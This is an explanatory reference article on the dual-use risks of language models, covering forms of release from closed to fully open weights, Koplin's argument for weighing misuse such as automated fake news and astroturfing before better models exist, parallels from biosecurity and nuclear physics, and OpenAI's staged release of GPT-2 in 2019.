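# Weighing the misuse of language models before better ones are released

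## Language models, dual use and the forms of release

A language model is a computer program trained to predict text. Given the start of a sentence, it calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is. Software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, producing a page after a few hundred rounds. Early papers on the subject call such programs "text generators". The page may be a translation or a product description, but it may also be a phishing email or a fake news report. Since 2019, developers have disagreed about how much of that risk they should assess before giving anyone else the model.

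The predictions depend on the model's weights. A model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the next. A large model has billions of weights. Training software, rather than a programmer, sets them. It feeds the network enormous amounts of text, checks its guesses and adjusts the weights after mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by a team that included more than 100 independent experts, this first round of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

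Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen data to change what it does. It needs far less data and computing power than the original training. A clinic might fine-tune a general model on medical notes so that it drafts better ones. Developers also fine-tune their models to refuse harmful requests, a safeguard they use alongside filtering inputs and outputs and monitoring users. But anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

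### Having the weights and using the model

A developer can share a trained model in two ways. It can release an open-weight model, publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Or it can offer hosted access, keeping the weights on its own servers and letting people send in text and receive text back.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a language model as both information and a tool. The information is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on. The file is also a tool because, on a suitable computer, it can do work such as writing the conclusion of an essay. Hosted access lets people use the tool without getting the file. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building and that the owner can cancel.

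A developer can try to publish the harmless part of a model and keep the rest. Microsoft tried something like this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies its own researchers considered often offensive. They published the model without the code that produces text. Users could not generate replies with what was published, but those who found substitute code online had the whole chatbot. Shevlane argues that people who know enough to get the model working can use it for anything, and that everyone else cannot use it at all.

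Publishing a model's files also doesn't ensure that people can use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on one's own machines took at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek derived from its larger ones could run on a personal computer. Users of a hosted chatbot need no such equipment, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that easy interfaces also help malicious people without technical skill. A hosted model may well therefore reach more people than a published one, though under much closer supervision.

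### What makes a technology dual use

In its broad sense, "dual use" covers any research or technology that people can use for good or bad purposes. Miller (2018) objects in *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that this definition includes almost everything. Farmers use machetes, for example, but killers also used them in the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

Miller sets out three ways to narrow the term "dual use". It can mean technology with both military and civilian purposes. It can mean technology with benefits and harms where the harms come through weapons of mass destruction. Or it can cover harm done with any kind of weapon, as well as large-scale harm done without one. Miller prefers the third definition, at least as a starting point, because some of the most worrying research, such as experiments that make dangerous viruses spread more easily, may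 have no military purpose and produce no weapon.

A narrower definition counts a technology as dual use only if it could do large-scale harm through malice or culpable negligence, which excludes accidents nobody could have foreseen. Whether language models meet this definition therefore depends on how much damage machine-written text can do, and anyone who argues for weighing their misuse before better ones exist has to show that the damage could be serious.

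The usual example of dual-use research in the life sciences is an experiment on the mousepox virus. Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, writes that the dual-use dilemma reached policymakers in 2001 with this experiment. Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations inserted a mouse gene for interleukin-4, a protein that regulates immune responses, into the virus. Jackson, Ramsay and colleagues (2001), in *Expression of mouse interleukin-4 by a recombinant ectromelia virus*, reported that the altered virus suppressed the immune response that normally protects resistant mice. Many mice with inherited resistance died, as did a significant number of resistant mice that the researchers had recently immunised.

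Evans writes that the virus killed every vaccinated mouse, but the original paper's summary describes a milder result. Even that result was alarming, because mousepox is related to smallpox, and someone who made the same change to smallpox might get a virus that the vaccine could not stop.

Specialists never agreed on what the Australians should have done. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) records that the Australian government judged publication safer, largely because it thought another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without seeing the danger. Some critics opposed publishing the result. Another team at the same institution thought the outcome was predictable and concluded that nobody should have run the experiment. Others credited the Australian paper with showing that a smallpox vaccine alone would not be enough,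 and with prompting work on drugs.

Lewis and colleagues want scientists to anticipate such hazards before the work begins, where they can. They point out that a late fight over secrecy draws attention to what people are trying to hide.

### From fully closed to fully open

Developers of language models have more options than a journal does. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, looked at systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the ways of releasing them on a scale of six steps. The developer's control mostly shrinks as the model becomes more open:

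| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | All use, since all use is in-house | Everything | Nothing is out |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a planned period | Use of the versions already out, well or badly depending on their form | The timing and form of the next version | Versions still on its servers, but no published weights |
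| Hosted access through an app | Answers to what they type | Requests and answers | The model and its filters, for everyone at once | One user's access, or everyone's |
| Hosted access through an API | The same, from inside their own programs | Accounts, volume and content | The same, plus usage limits and rules for applications | One customer's access, or everyone's |
| Downloadable | The weights | Very little beyond traces online | Only future versions | The official download, but no copies |
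| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | Very little beyond traces online | Only future versions | The official download, but no copies |

A developer can keep a model fully closed and still tell the public that it exists. Google announced its image generator Imagen, and its sister company DeepMind announced the language model Gopher, but only the companies' own staff could study these systems.

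An API, or application programming interface, lets other people's software call the model. Solaiman counts apps and APIs as separate steps because outsiders can do more with an API. They can build products, run systematic tests and sometimes fine-tune the model remotely. Apps and APIs are both hosted access, since the weights stay on the host's servers.

Developers' control over a language model drops most sharply when they let people download it instead of only offering access through an API. Sites that host models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards this as a real barrier to casual users, but removal doesn't affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. A company that finds a fault in a model it offers through an API can fix it for every user at once, whereas users of an open-weight model may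 never install the corrected version.

Full openness also gives people what they need to rebuild the model with changes. Solaiman's examples are GPT-J, from the volunteer collective EleutherAI, and BLOOM, from BigScience, a research community of over 1,000 people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a slightly finer scale and puts BLOOM one step short of fully open, because its licence forbids certain uses. That restriction matters less in practice than it sounds because, as Solaiman concedes, a licence is hard to enforce when nobody can see what people do with their copies.

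The scale is still in use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) builds on it and on Shevlane's work, notes that both leave the decision to the developer, and proposes that regulators administer the levels of access instead.

### What, when and to whom

Staged release fits poorly on Solaiman's scale because it describes a schedule, while the other steps describe what outsiders receive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves it off its own version of the scale and lists it among the precautions a developer can take. This is clearer, because a developer has to decide what to release (the weights, or only the use of them), when, and to whom. People often treat these decisions as the single question of whether a model is "open".

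Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron in three sizes, and the largest writes persuasive political articles in forty languages.

The company could stage the release by size. It would publish the weights of the smallest Heron in January, the middle one in May and the largest in November, looking for misuse in between. This is staged release in the strict sense, with weaker versions first and a review between stages. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, considers size a crude way to control misuse. A smaller model is generally worse at everything, including both translation and propaganda, so holding back the large one does not separate good uses from bad. Misuse of the small Heron is also an imperfect guide to misuse of the large one, which the company is holding back because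 people could misuse it in ways the small one does not allow.

The company could instead keep all three sizes of Heron private until November and then publish them together. Nobody outside the company could misuse the model before then, but the company would also learn nothing from outside use. Beyond postponing misuse, the ten-month delay helps only if people use it to prepare, for example by testing the model or warning the platforms where its articles would appear.

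Or it could go by user. The company puts the largest Heron on its servers in January and opens it to fifty vetted researchers, later to approved businesses, and in the end to anyone with an account. The best version is in use from the first day, and a customer who abuses it loses the log-in. A great deal now hangs on the vetting, which a patient liar may pass. (Confusingly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "staged" for this widening of the circle.)

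A developer can combine these decisions, but some combinations are fragile. If the company emailed Heron's weights to its fifty researchers, it would be relying on all fifty not to share the file. Solaiman calls such gating of downloads unreliable for this reason, though still a partial barrier. Hosting first and publishing later can also go wrong. Stability AI hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

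### Why timing matters

The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980, is that people usually learn what a technology does to society only once its spread has become irreversible. Shevlane uses it to compare two ways of releasing language models in steps. A developer that publishes weights in stages can't reverse any stage, and it has only poor means of observing what people do with one model before it releases the next. If it gradually widens hosted access instead, it can see much of the use directly and reverse each step. Meta, for example, took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days, after people pointed to risks such as disinformation.

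Banning a use after customers have built products on it disrupts their business, which gives the company a reason to look for a milder remedy. A ban also leaves text that the model has already written in circulation. Hosted access offers no protection once the weights get out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but it expressed doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

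Still, a developer that hosts its model can reverse a release. If someone discovers in December that the largest Heron is very good at impersonating election officials, a company that kept the weights on its servers can block that use or shut the model down the same day. If the company published the weights in November, it can issue a warning and a corrected version, but every copy of the old one will still work.

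## The argument for weighing misuse before better text generators exist

In 2023 the ethicist Julian Koplin published *Dual-use implications of AI text generation*, a paper he had mostly written before OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT made text generators famous. His main examples are GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four stages in 2019, and its much larger successor, GPT-3. He argues that people ought to think through the misuse of such programs "before better models are developed and made widely available". Koplin doesn't number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

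1. Text generators already produce writing that many readers find credible, and better ones are coming.
2. People could use them, through malice or carelessness, to do serious harm on a large scale.
3. A technology that people could misuse in that way is dual use, however the harm comes about.
4. Everyone with some control over a dual-use technology shares a responsibility to reduce the risk, while weighing it against the benefits.
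5. Some of the measures that would reduce the risk work only before a better model exists, or before everyone has it.
6. Therefore researchers, companies, funders and governments should work out how to deal with misuse before anyone builds better text generators and releases them widely.

Koplin leaves the fifth step mostly implicit, though he describes a window in which people know about the risks but nobody has yet used the technology maliciously.

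The conclusion is weaker than it may seem. A company could think hard about misuse, decide that the benefits are greater and publish its model without contradicting anything in the list. Koplin recommends no particular course of action. Justifying a restriction would also require some idea of how bad the harms would be and how likely they are, and most of the disagreement is about that.

For the first step, Koplin relies on an experiment that Kreps and McCain reported in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019. They showed each of 500 people one of four articles about the seizure of a North Korean ship. One came from the *New York Times*, and a mid-sized version of GPT-2 had written the other three. Between 58 and 72% of readers found the machine-written articles credible, against 83% for the real one. Koplin reasons that larger models would narrow the gap, which seems right. But the experiment only measured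 whether people believe an article they are given, not whether anyone would bother to spread such articles or whether readers would change their votes.

### Three threats

Koplin's first worry is automated fake news. People who want to discredit a government or a product with invented articles have to pay writers, and a text generator would remove most of that cost. He cites research finding that false news travels further and faster on social media than true news, so a larger supply of it might do disproportionate damage.

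People could also use text generators for "astroturfing", which means faking grassroots support, for example by posting hundreds of messages in favour of a policy under different names. A program can word each message differently, which makes the support look real. It can do the same with product reviews. Such posts mislead people about what others think, and Koplin also expects their volume to drown out genuine discussion.

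Koplin's remaining threat does not require anyone to intend harm. Websites that live on advertising could fill up with cheap text that nobody has checked. GPT-3 made basic errors about the world. In one test, it wrote that mixing cranberry juice with grape juice produces a deadly poison. In another test, on medical advice, it encouraged someone asking for help with depression to kill themselves. Koplin considers publishing such output carelessly a kind of culpable negligence.

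He admits that people were already doing all of this without machines. What is new is how easily they could do it at scale. The second step of the argument is therefore a forecast of how much of this people would do, based on evidence from 2019 to 2021, and its accuracy depends on what propagandists and publishers later did.

### Why call this dual use?

Nuclear physics and virology are called "dual use" because their misuse could kill enormous numbers of people. Even large numbers of fake reviews seem mild by comparison, and Koplin asks whether he is stretching the term.

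He thinks not, because what matters morally is the risk to human life and happiness, whatever produces it. Some definitions tie dual use to a list of dangerous microbes or chemicals, which leaves out equally harmful technologies from other fields. Like Miller, he doesn't want the term to cover everything that someone might misuse, so his test is how much harm could result.

He thinks text generators pass the test because they threaten personal autonomy and democracy. People who can't tell what is true can't make informed decisions about their own lives or how to vote. Political disinformation may also make people cynical or extreme.

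The defence holds under the definition. It is consistent with Miller's point that large-scale harm needn't involve a weapon, and careless publishing fits the clause about negligence. But if the degree of harm is the test, it needs a threshold, and Koplin sets none. A slight rise in disinformation would hardly justify the controls that governments set up for smallpox. So the label establishes that the question deserves attention, but not how strong the response should be.

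### The dual-use pipeline

Koplin complains that the debate about text generators has dealt almost entirely with release. He borrows a wider picture from the ethics of biology, the "dual-use pipeline". For a technology to do serious harm, somebody has to conceive and carry out the research, malicious people have to get hold of the result, and they have to use it effectively. Each stage offers a chance to intervene:

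| Stage | Measures Koplin discusses | Who would carry them out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing research | Training in dual-use risks; codes of conduct | Universities, professional associations |
| | Declining to do or fund the riskiest projects | Researchers, companies, investors, public funders |
| | Review by an ethics committee, voluntary or compulsory | Universities, companies, governments |
| Spreading the results | Releasing weaker models first; limiting who gets access | Developers |
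| | Conditions on publishing | Journals, research institutions |
| | Advice or binding rulings on what to release | An independent board |
| | Censorship | Governments |
| Limiting harm after misuse | Tools that detect machine-written text | Researchers, social media companies |
| | Changes to how platforms circulate news | Social media companies |
| | Penalties for spreading fake news | Legislators |
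| | Teaching people to judge sources | Schools and other educators |

Koplin has limited hopes for codes of conduct at the research stage. In one controlled study, researchers showed half of a group of technology professionals a professional association's code, then gave the whole group the same ethical problems. The two halves' answers did not differ significantly. He has more hope for training that institutions build into everyday research, and for committees like those that review medical studies. Funders can also set conditions. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, supports work on especially dangerous viruses only if the scientific benefits outweigh the risk of misuse and the laboratory can do the work securely.

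He also wanted practical guidance for researchers, like the self-assessment questionnaire that the World Health Organization offers to laboratories. Language researchers have since begun to write such guidance. Drawing on a survey of people in the field, *Thorny Roses* (2023) proposes a dual-use checklist that conferences could add to their existing ethics procedures.

Measures at the bottom of the pipeline limit the damage misuse can do, much as vaccination would limit the damage from a terrorist releasing polio. Propaganda, for example, does less damage among readers who check where a story comes from. Koplin notes that these measures would also help against human-written disinformation. He is less sure about detectors, which looked promising for GPT-2 but might fail on newer models.

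Koplin calls such a combination of measures a "web of prevention", a term he takes from Miller and from Michael Selgelid, another ethicist of dual-use research. No measure has to be perfect if several different people each stop some of the misuse. If one measure at each of the three stages stops half of all attempts, and the three work independently, only one attempt in eight succeeds. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because a government's propaganda office could probably train its own model, hire people to edit the output and get past the platforms' filters. The measures would therefore stop amateurs far more reliably than professionals.

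For the middle of the pipeline, Koplin points to an existing biology board, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Selgelid (2009) reports in *Governance of dual-use research* that the government set up the board in 2004 on the recommendation of the National Research Council, which advises it on science. The board develops criteria for spotting worrying research and sometimes reviews individual papers. In 2005 it voted unanimously for publication of a paper by scientists who had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed at least 20 million people. The journal's editor then wrote that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it.

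He was free to do so because sending a paper to the board was voluntary and its decisions were not binding. The Federation of American Scientists adds in *Dual Use Research* that the board's advice still has some influence, because the government pays for most American science and a laboratory that ignores the board could lose funding. A similar board for language models would lack that financial influence, since companies pay for the largest models themselves. Koplin suggests a mixed panel of officials, computer scientists, security experts and ethicists, and leaves open whether its rulings should be binding.

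### Szilard and the chain reaction

Koplin says that release practices are "no panacea", because withholding a discovery achieves little if someone else publishes the same thing shortly afterwards. His example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in early 1939 that a uranium atom split by a neutron might release more neutrons, which would split more atoms. Such a chain reaction could power a city or a bomb. While Szilard was trying to persuade colleagues to keep quiet, a French team published, which Koplin says made the question of secrecy moot.

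Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) gives a fuller and less tidy history. Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February, saying that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his work on uranium but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French assumed that the idea had been dropped and published their finding that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

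A chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each split released, and that number was still unpublished. Fermi's and Szilard's groups had agreed to hold back their own papers. On 31 March Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Leading British physicists supported the plan. Joliot's team replied that it was reasonable but came too late, since the American press had already reported similar work in Washington. In fact the Washington group had found a different and harmless effect. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. That paper led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

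Weart judges that the plan came "within an inch of success". It failed because of a late cable and a misleading news report as well as competition between laboratories, so the case is weaker evidence that secrecy is futile than Koplin's short version implies.

What happened next, however, suggests that withholding a result can matter a great deal when rivals don't find it themselves. In 1940 Fermi found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which makes it suitable for a nuclear reactor. Szilard urged him to keep the figure secret. Fermi lost his temper, but complied after the head of the group, George Pegram, sided with Szilard. German scientists measured carbon later that year, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have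 changed the course of the war.

### How long a head start lasts

Koplin gives no formula, but his point about release fits into a simple rule, offered here as this reference's own illustration:

**head start = the shorter of (a) the developer's delay and (b) the time until someone else releases an equal**

A head start is the time defenders have before a capability is available to everyone, from any source. Suppose the company that trained the imaginary model Heron holds back the largest version for nine months, but a rival publishes an equally good model after four. The head start is four months, and it would still have been four if the company had waited eighteen.

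Now suppose that social media companies need six months to build a filter for Heron's articles. Even if they begin on the first day, the rival's model arrives two months before the filter is ready. If Heron's developer lets the companies' engineers test the model privately, and this cuts the work to three months, the filter is ready a month before the rival's model arrives. If nobody starts until the model is public, the head start provides no protection.

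A developer rarely knows how close its rivals are, and this uncertainty makes delaying a release less useful than it looks. If the developer plans to wait six months and a rival is equally likely to publish after two months or ten, the head start will be either two months or six. That averages four months, even though the rival takes six on average. A rival that takes ten months doesn't lengthen the head start beyond six, because the developer's own release ends it.

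Koplin knew of two such cases. Two master's students had published their own replica of the largest GPT-2 model before OpenAI released the original, and a volunteer group had published GPT-J, which he regarded as a rival to GPT-3. It is debatable whether either model equalled its OpenAI counterpart. But a head start depends on whether the copy is good enough for the misuse that people fear, and a propagandist may not need the best model.

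### Expected utility and precaution

A developer that has estimated its likely head start still has to decide whether to publish. Koplin mentions two ways of making such decisions. One is to maximise expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option and choosing the option with the highest total. The other is to follow a precautionary principle, which gives more weight to serious harm than that calculation does.

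Thomas Douglas, in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem* (2013), calculates the expected value of a project that might make a flu virus spread through the air. The project has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected result is 0.5 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 100,000, or a net loss of 2,500 lives. Abandoning the project has an expected result of zero, so by this method the scientist should abandon it even though an attack is unlikely.

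There is no single precautionary principle to set against this. In a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), the philosopher Steve Clarke counts at least 20 versions and traces the idea to dissatisfaction with cost–benefit analysis. One can model Koplin's description simply by counting serious harms several times.

Say that publishing Heron's weights would bring benefits worth 100 units, and that a propaganda campaign which ruined a national election would cost 3,000. Keeping the model private is worth 0. The numbers are invented, and the cautious method here counts the harm three times:

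| Chance of a ruined election | Expected utility of publishing | The same with harm tripled | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 − 15 = 85 | 100 − 45 = 55 | Both methods publish |
| 2% | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − 180 = −80 | They disagree |
| 5% | 100 − 150 = −50 | 100 − 450 = −350 | Both methods hold back |

The methods disagree when the chance lies between about 1.1% and 3.3%. Below that range even the cautious developer publishes, and above it even the bold one doesn't. Nobody could have estimated the chance that precisely for a new text generator. Koplin notes that the precautionary principle is arguably most useful when the chances are this hard to estimate. One version of the principle forbids any step that might lead to disaster. It needs no probabilities and would keep Heron private in every row, but it would be hard to apply consistently. If defenders needed Heron to recognise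 a hostile government's propaganda, withholding it might also lead to disaster, so this version would forbid both publishing Heron and withholding it.

Szilard and Fermi had a similar disagreement. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative about the chain reaction. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, whereas Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and prepare for it. Fermi put the chance at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. One needn't be especially cautious to agree with Rabi, since small chances of enormous losses also matter in an expected-utility calculation.

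Douglas's example assumes that nobody else would make the discovery. Once he drops that assumption, the scientist is choosing between two gambles, because the harm may come even if she does nothing. The same applies to Heron. Suppose there is a 75% chance that a rival will publish an equal model at once, and that a second such model adds neither benefit nor harm. At a 2% risk, publishing is still worth 40 units in expected utility, but holding back is now worth 30 instead of 0, so the difference falls from 40 units to 10. Under the cautious method, holding back is still the better choice, but its advantage also falls to a quarter of what it was. As in the head-start problem, the developer's decision matters less the sooner an equal model arrives.

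### Who should decide?

Either developers or governments could make these judgements. People in the life sciences have argued for decades over who should, and Koplin expects the same dispute in AI.

Selgelid doubts that scientists can govern themselves. Judging the danger of the mousepox paper required secret information about who might have access to smallpox. Scientists also need publications for their careers, and people who devote their lives to research tend to value it above security. But he sees the opposite bias in officials, who may censor important science without recognising its importance. He also worries that controls on research could lead to wider controls on speech. Others think self-regulation could strike a better balance. Koplin cites David Resnik, who argues that a well-developed system could protect both openness and society, at least if scientists take part in good faith.

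Some of these arguments apply differently to language models. A company knows more about its own unreleased model than any government does, which counts against the officials here. But the company also has a far larger conflict of interest than a biologist who wants another publication.

Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014), in *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, remark that scientists, like most interest groups, prefer self-regulation. They accept self-regulation as a practical solution for publications, but want independent review as a condition of public research money. *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) describes an earlier US step in that direction, a federal policy that told agencies to review proposed and ongoing projects involving any of 15 dangerous microbes and toxins. If the researchers couldn't agree on an acceptable plan for reducing the risk, the agency could classify the work or withdraw its funding.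 Review started this early because a finished manuscript is almost impossible to contain. This reasoning is close to the fifth step of Koplin's argument, and the NSABB had been recommending early review for six years. The policy covered only federally funded research, so a similar policy for language models would miss most of the companies that build the leading ones.

*The dual use of research ethics committees* (2018) acknowledges that censorship restricts academic freedom, but argues that freedom for its own sake may not outweigh preventing mass casualties. Koplin likewise holds that openness can't always come first, because nobody should publish an easy recipe for something as deadly as smallpox. He calls this an extreme case. Most research, including most work on language models, is less one-sided, so the example gives little guidance about it.

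The best evidence for self-regulation may be that the nuclear physicists went on to censor their own papers. In April 1940 Szilard asked a US government committee to help keep uranium research secret, and an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. They began that summer, when Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest among a limited number of researchers. Authors could expect publication later, with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. According to Weart, the government took no part in this arrangement.

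But France was falling to the German army at the time, and almost every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office. AI companies compete for customers and can publish a model on their own websites. A voluntary agreement among them would have to survive with no common enemy and no one editor controlling publication, and any company could end the others' head start by leaving.

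### Can anyone forecast the harm?

Koplin asks people to think about misuse before a better model exists, when they know least about it. This lack of knowledge is one half of the Collingridge dilemma. The other half is that by the time people can see the harms, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, *The Social Control of Technology*, 1980). Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, whole cities depended on cars.

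Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, rather than to skip forecasting and wait. People will make mistakes about new technologies, so they should be able to discover an error quickly and undo it easily. That favours hosted access over publishing the weights, whatever the misuse turns out to be.

Croy thinks Collingridge goes too far. Being able to reverse a decision costs money, and nobody can tell whether it is worth the money without some idea of how bad the mistakes might be. If people were as ignorant as Collingridge says, they might as well choose at random. Croy answers that prediction comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was new, but people could forecast its effects much better than anyone could have forecast the effects of the car in 1908.

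A text generator is more like the electric car. Human propagandists and spammers had already shown what people do with persuasive text, so Koplin had some evidence to go on. But all three threats on his list concern what readers come to believe, and it is easy to see now that he left out computer code, which is also text. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes an approach that suits this kind of uncertainty, in which researchers explore a range of possible futures instead of trying to predict one. Koplin's call to think things through makes better sense as advice of that kind. Following it can't supply the probabilities that an expected-utility calculation needs, but it can turn up cases worth testing before release.

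### Do speculative harms crowd out present ones?

Attention and money are limited, and a researcher who spends a year studying hypothetical propaganda campaigns cannot use that time to work on a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice today. Warnings can also do damage. A reviewer pointed out to Koplin that telling people about machine-written fake news could make them distrust all news, which would also be bad for democracy.

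The objection does not apply to part of his proposal. The careless, low-quality text he warned about was already visible when he wrote, and GPT-3 had already given bad advice to a depressed person. Teaching people to check sources is worthwhile even if nobody ever automates propaganda.

The reply doesn't extend to the decision whether to build a model in the first place. Koplin suggests that developers might choose not to build more convincing models at all, which would mean certain losses for the people those models could have helped, in exchange for avoiding a harm that might never arise. (Developers have since built far more capable models, so it is too late to make that choice about those.) It seems reasonable to ask for stronger evidence for a measure the more people stand to lose from it, and a single standard for the whole web of prevention would obscure how much the measures differ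 in this respect.

### Does restriction concentrate power?

A developer that withholds a model can still use it, sell access to it and decide who else may benefit. If a government takes over the decision, officials gain that power instead. A restriction meant to protect democracy from propaganda could therefore leave the most persuasive writing tool in the hands of a few companies or one state. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 met similar suspicion from the start. Koplin reports that some critics thought it irresponsible not to release such a model and attributed the caution to a wish for publicity.

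Koplin's main answer is to spread decisions across several groups. In a web of prevention no single body controls everything, and a mixed panel would include people who don't profit from the model. This would help prevent arbitrary or self-serving decisions, but it wouldn't change who holds the weights. Koplin also says little about what a company might do with a model it keeps for itself.

The objection is strongest when a restriction lasts. Holding a model back for four months while platforms prepare gives a company a brief advantage, but never sharing it may give the company a permanent one. Measures that act after text is generated, such as better filters and more sceptical readers, avoid this problem because they don't depend on keeping the model from anyone. But these measures take time and often require access to the model, so someone has to restrict it in the meantime. Critics have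 much less reason to suspect a company's motives if it names an end date and lets outsiders test the model.

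## GPT-2: a model released in four stages in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and said it would not publish the full version. By November it had published all four sizes, smallest first. In between, its staff and outside researchers tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing, whether extremists could adapt the model and whether software could recognise its output. Koplin drew on this case for his argument, and it is the first in which a developer tried something like what he recommends and recorded the results.

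### The announcement

According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of text taken from 8 million web pages. To exclude low-quality pages, the researchers used only those that had been shared on the discussion site Reddit in links that earned at least three points from other users. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT, but its design was otherwise much the same.

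The writing was a clear step forward, though. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It did much worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, it could write a review for a given product type and star rating.

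OpenAI listed four malicious uses that it could foresee:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- mass-producing abusive or fake posts for social media
- mass-producing spam and phishing messages

OpenAI therefore withheld the weights of the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of GPT-2 and the code for generating text with it.

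OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other groups could rebuild the model, but hoped that few would do so at first and that researchers would gain some time to discuss what such models might do. It also thought AI would eventually need norms about what to publish, as biotechnology and computer security already did, and offered GPT-2 as a case to learn from. It promised to return to the subject in six months.

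The February text doesn't mention stages. OpenAI first publicly described a plan to release the model in stages in May, although *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), its final report on the case, describes this as the approach from the start. (Irene Solaiman later devised the six-step scale of release.) The staff may always have meant to publish the rest, but in February outsiders saw a model withheld with no end date, and much of the criticism that winter was about that.

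### From one stage to the next

The stages went as follows:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Count in early posts | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Text written by all four sizes, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | A first version of the report and a template agreement for sharing models |
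| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and the final report |

The two sets of numbers refer to the same models. OpenAI later explained that its original counts were wrong, in a note on the page where it shares the code.

For the May release, OpenAI said it had considered how easily different users could get coherent text out of each model size, how much human help that took, and how soon others would publish something similar. It had also weighed what it knew or suspected about use of the small model, demonstrations such as the review writer, demand from people with good purposes, and outside advice. It didn't say how much each factor counted, and it admitted it was unsure about some of them. It concluded that the 355-million-parameter model was riskier than the small one but much less risky than the largest, and that many groups could already train something as good.

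The file of sample text may have been the most useful thing OpenAI published in May. It contained about 250,000 samples for each combination of model and settings, including the two models that were still private. Someone building a detector could study the largest model's output six months before anyone could download the model. In Shevlane's terms, OpenAI gave out information without the tool, since nobody can generate new propaganda with a fixed collection of text.

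In August OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model, though it still had concerns. It cited the first survey by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain, the survey Koplin relied on, and said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. It also thought that detectors were not yet good enough. But it had found little sign of misuse and many good uses, such as a program that completes programmers' code, and it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It planned to release the largest version within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the new model changed its mind, but it did not say how much misuse that would take.

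When OpenAI published the last model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse and said readers found the text only slightly more credible. Other developers had already released larger language models, but OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its plan in order to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. At least part of the last delay therefore served as a demonstration, and it can't have protected anyone from the models that were already out.

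### Watching for attackers

OpenAI had to judge whether anyone was preparing to misuse the smaller models. Solaiman and colleagues sort possible attackers into three classes by skill and resources. The least capable have little of either and may be ideologues or just curious. Those in the middle can program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a spam tool. The most capable are advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a state.

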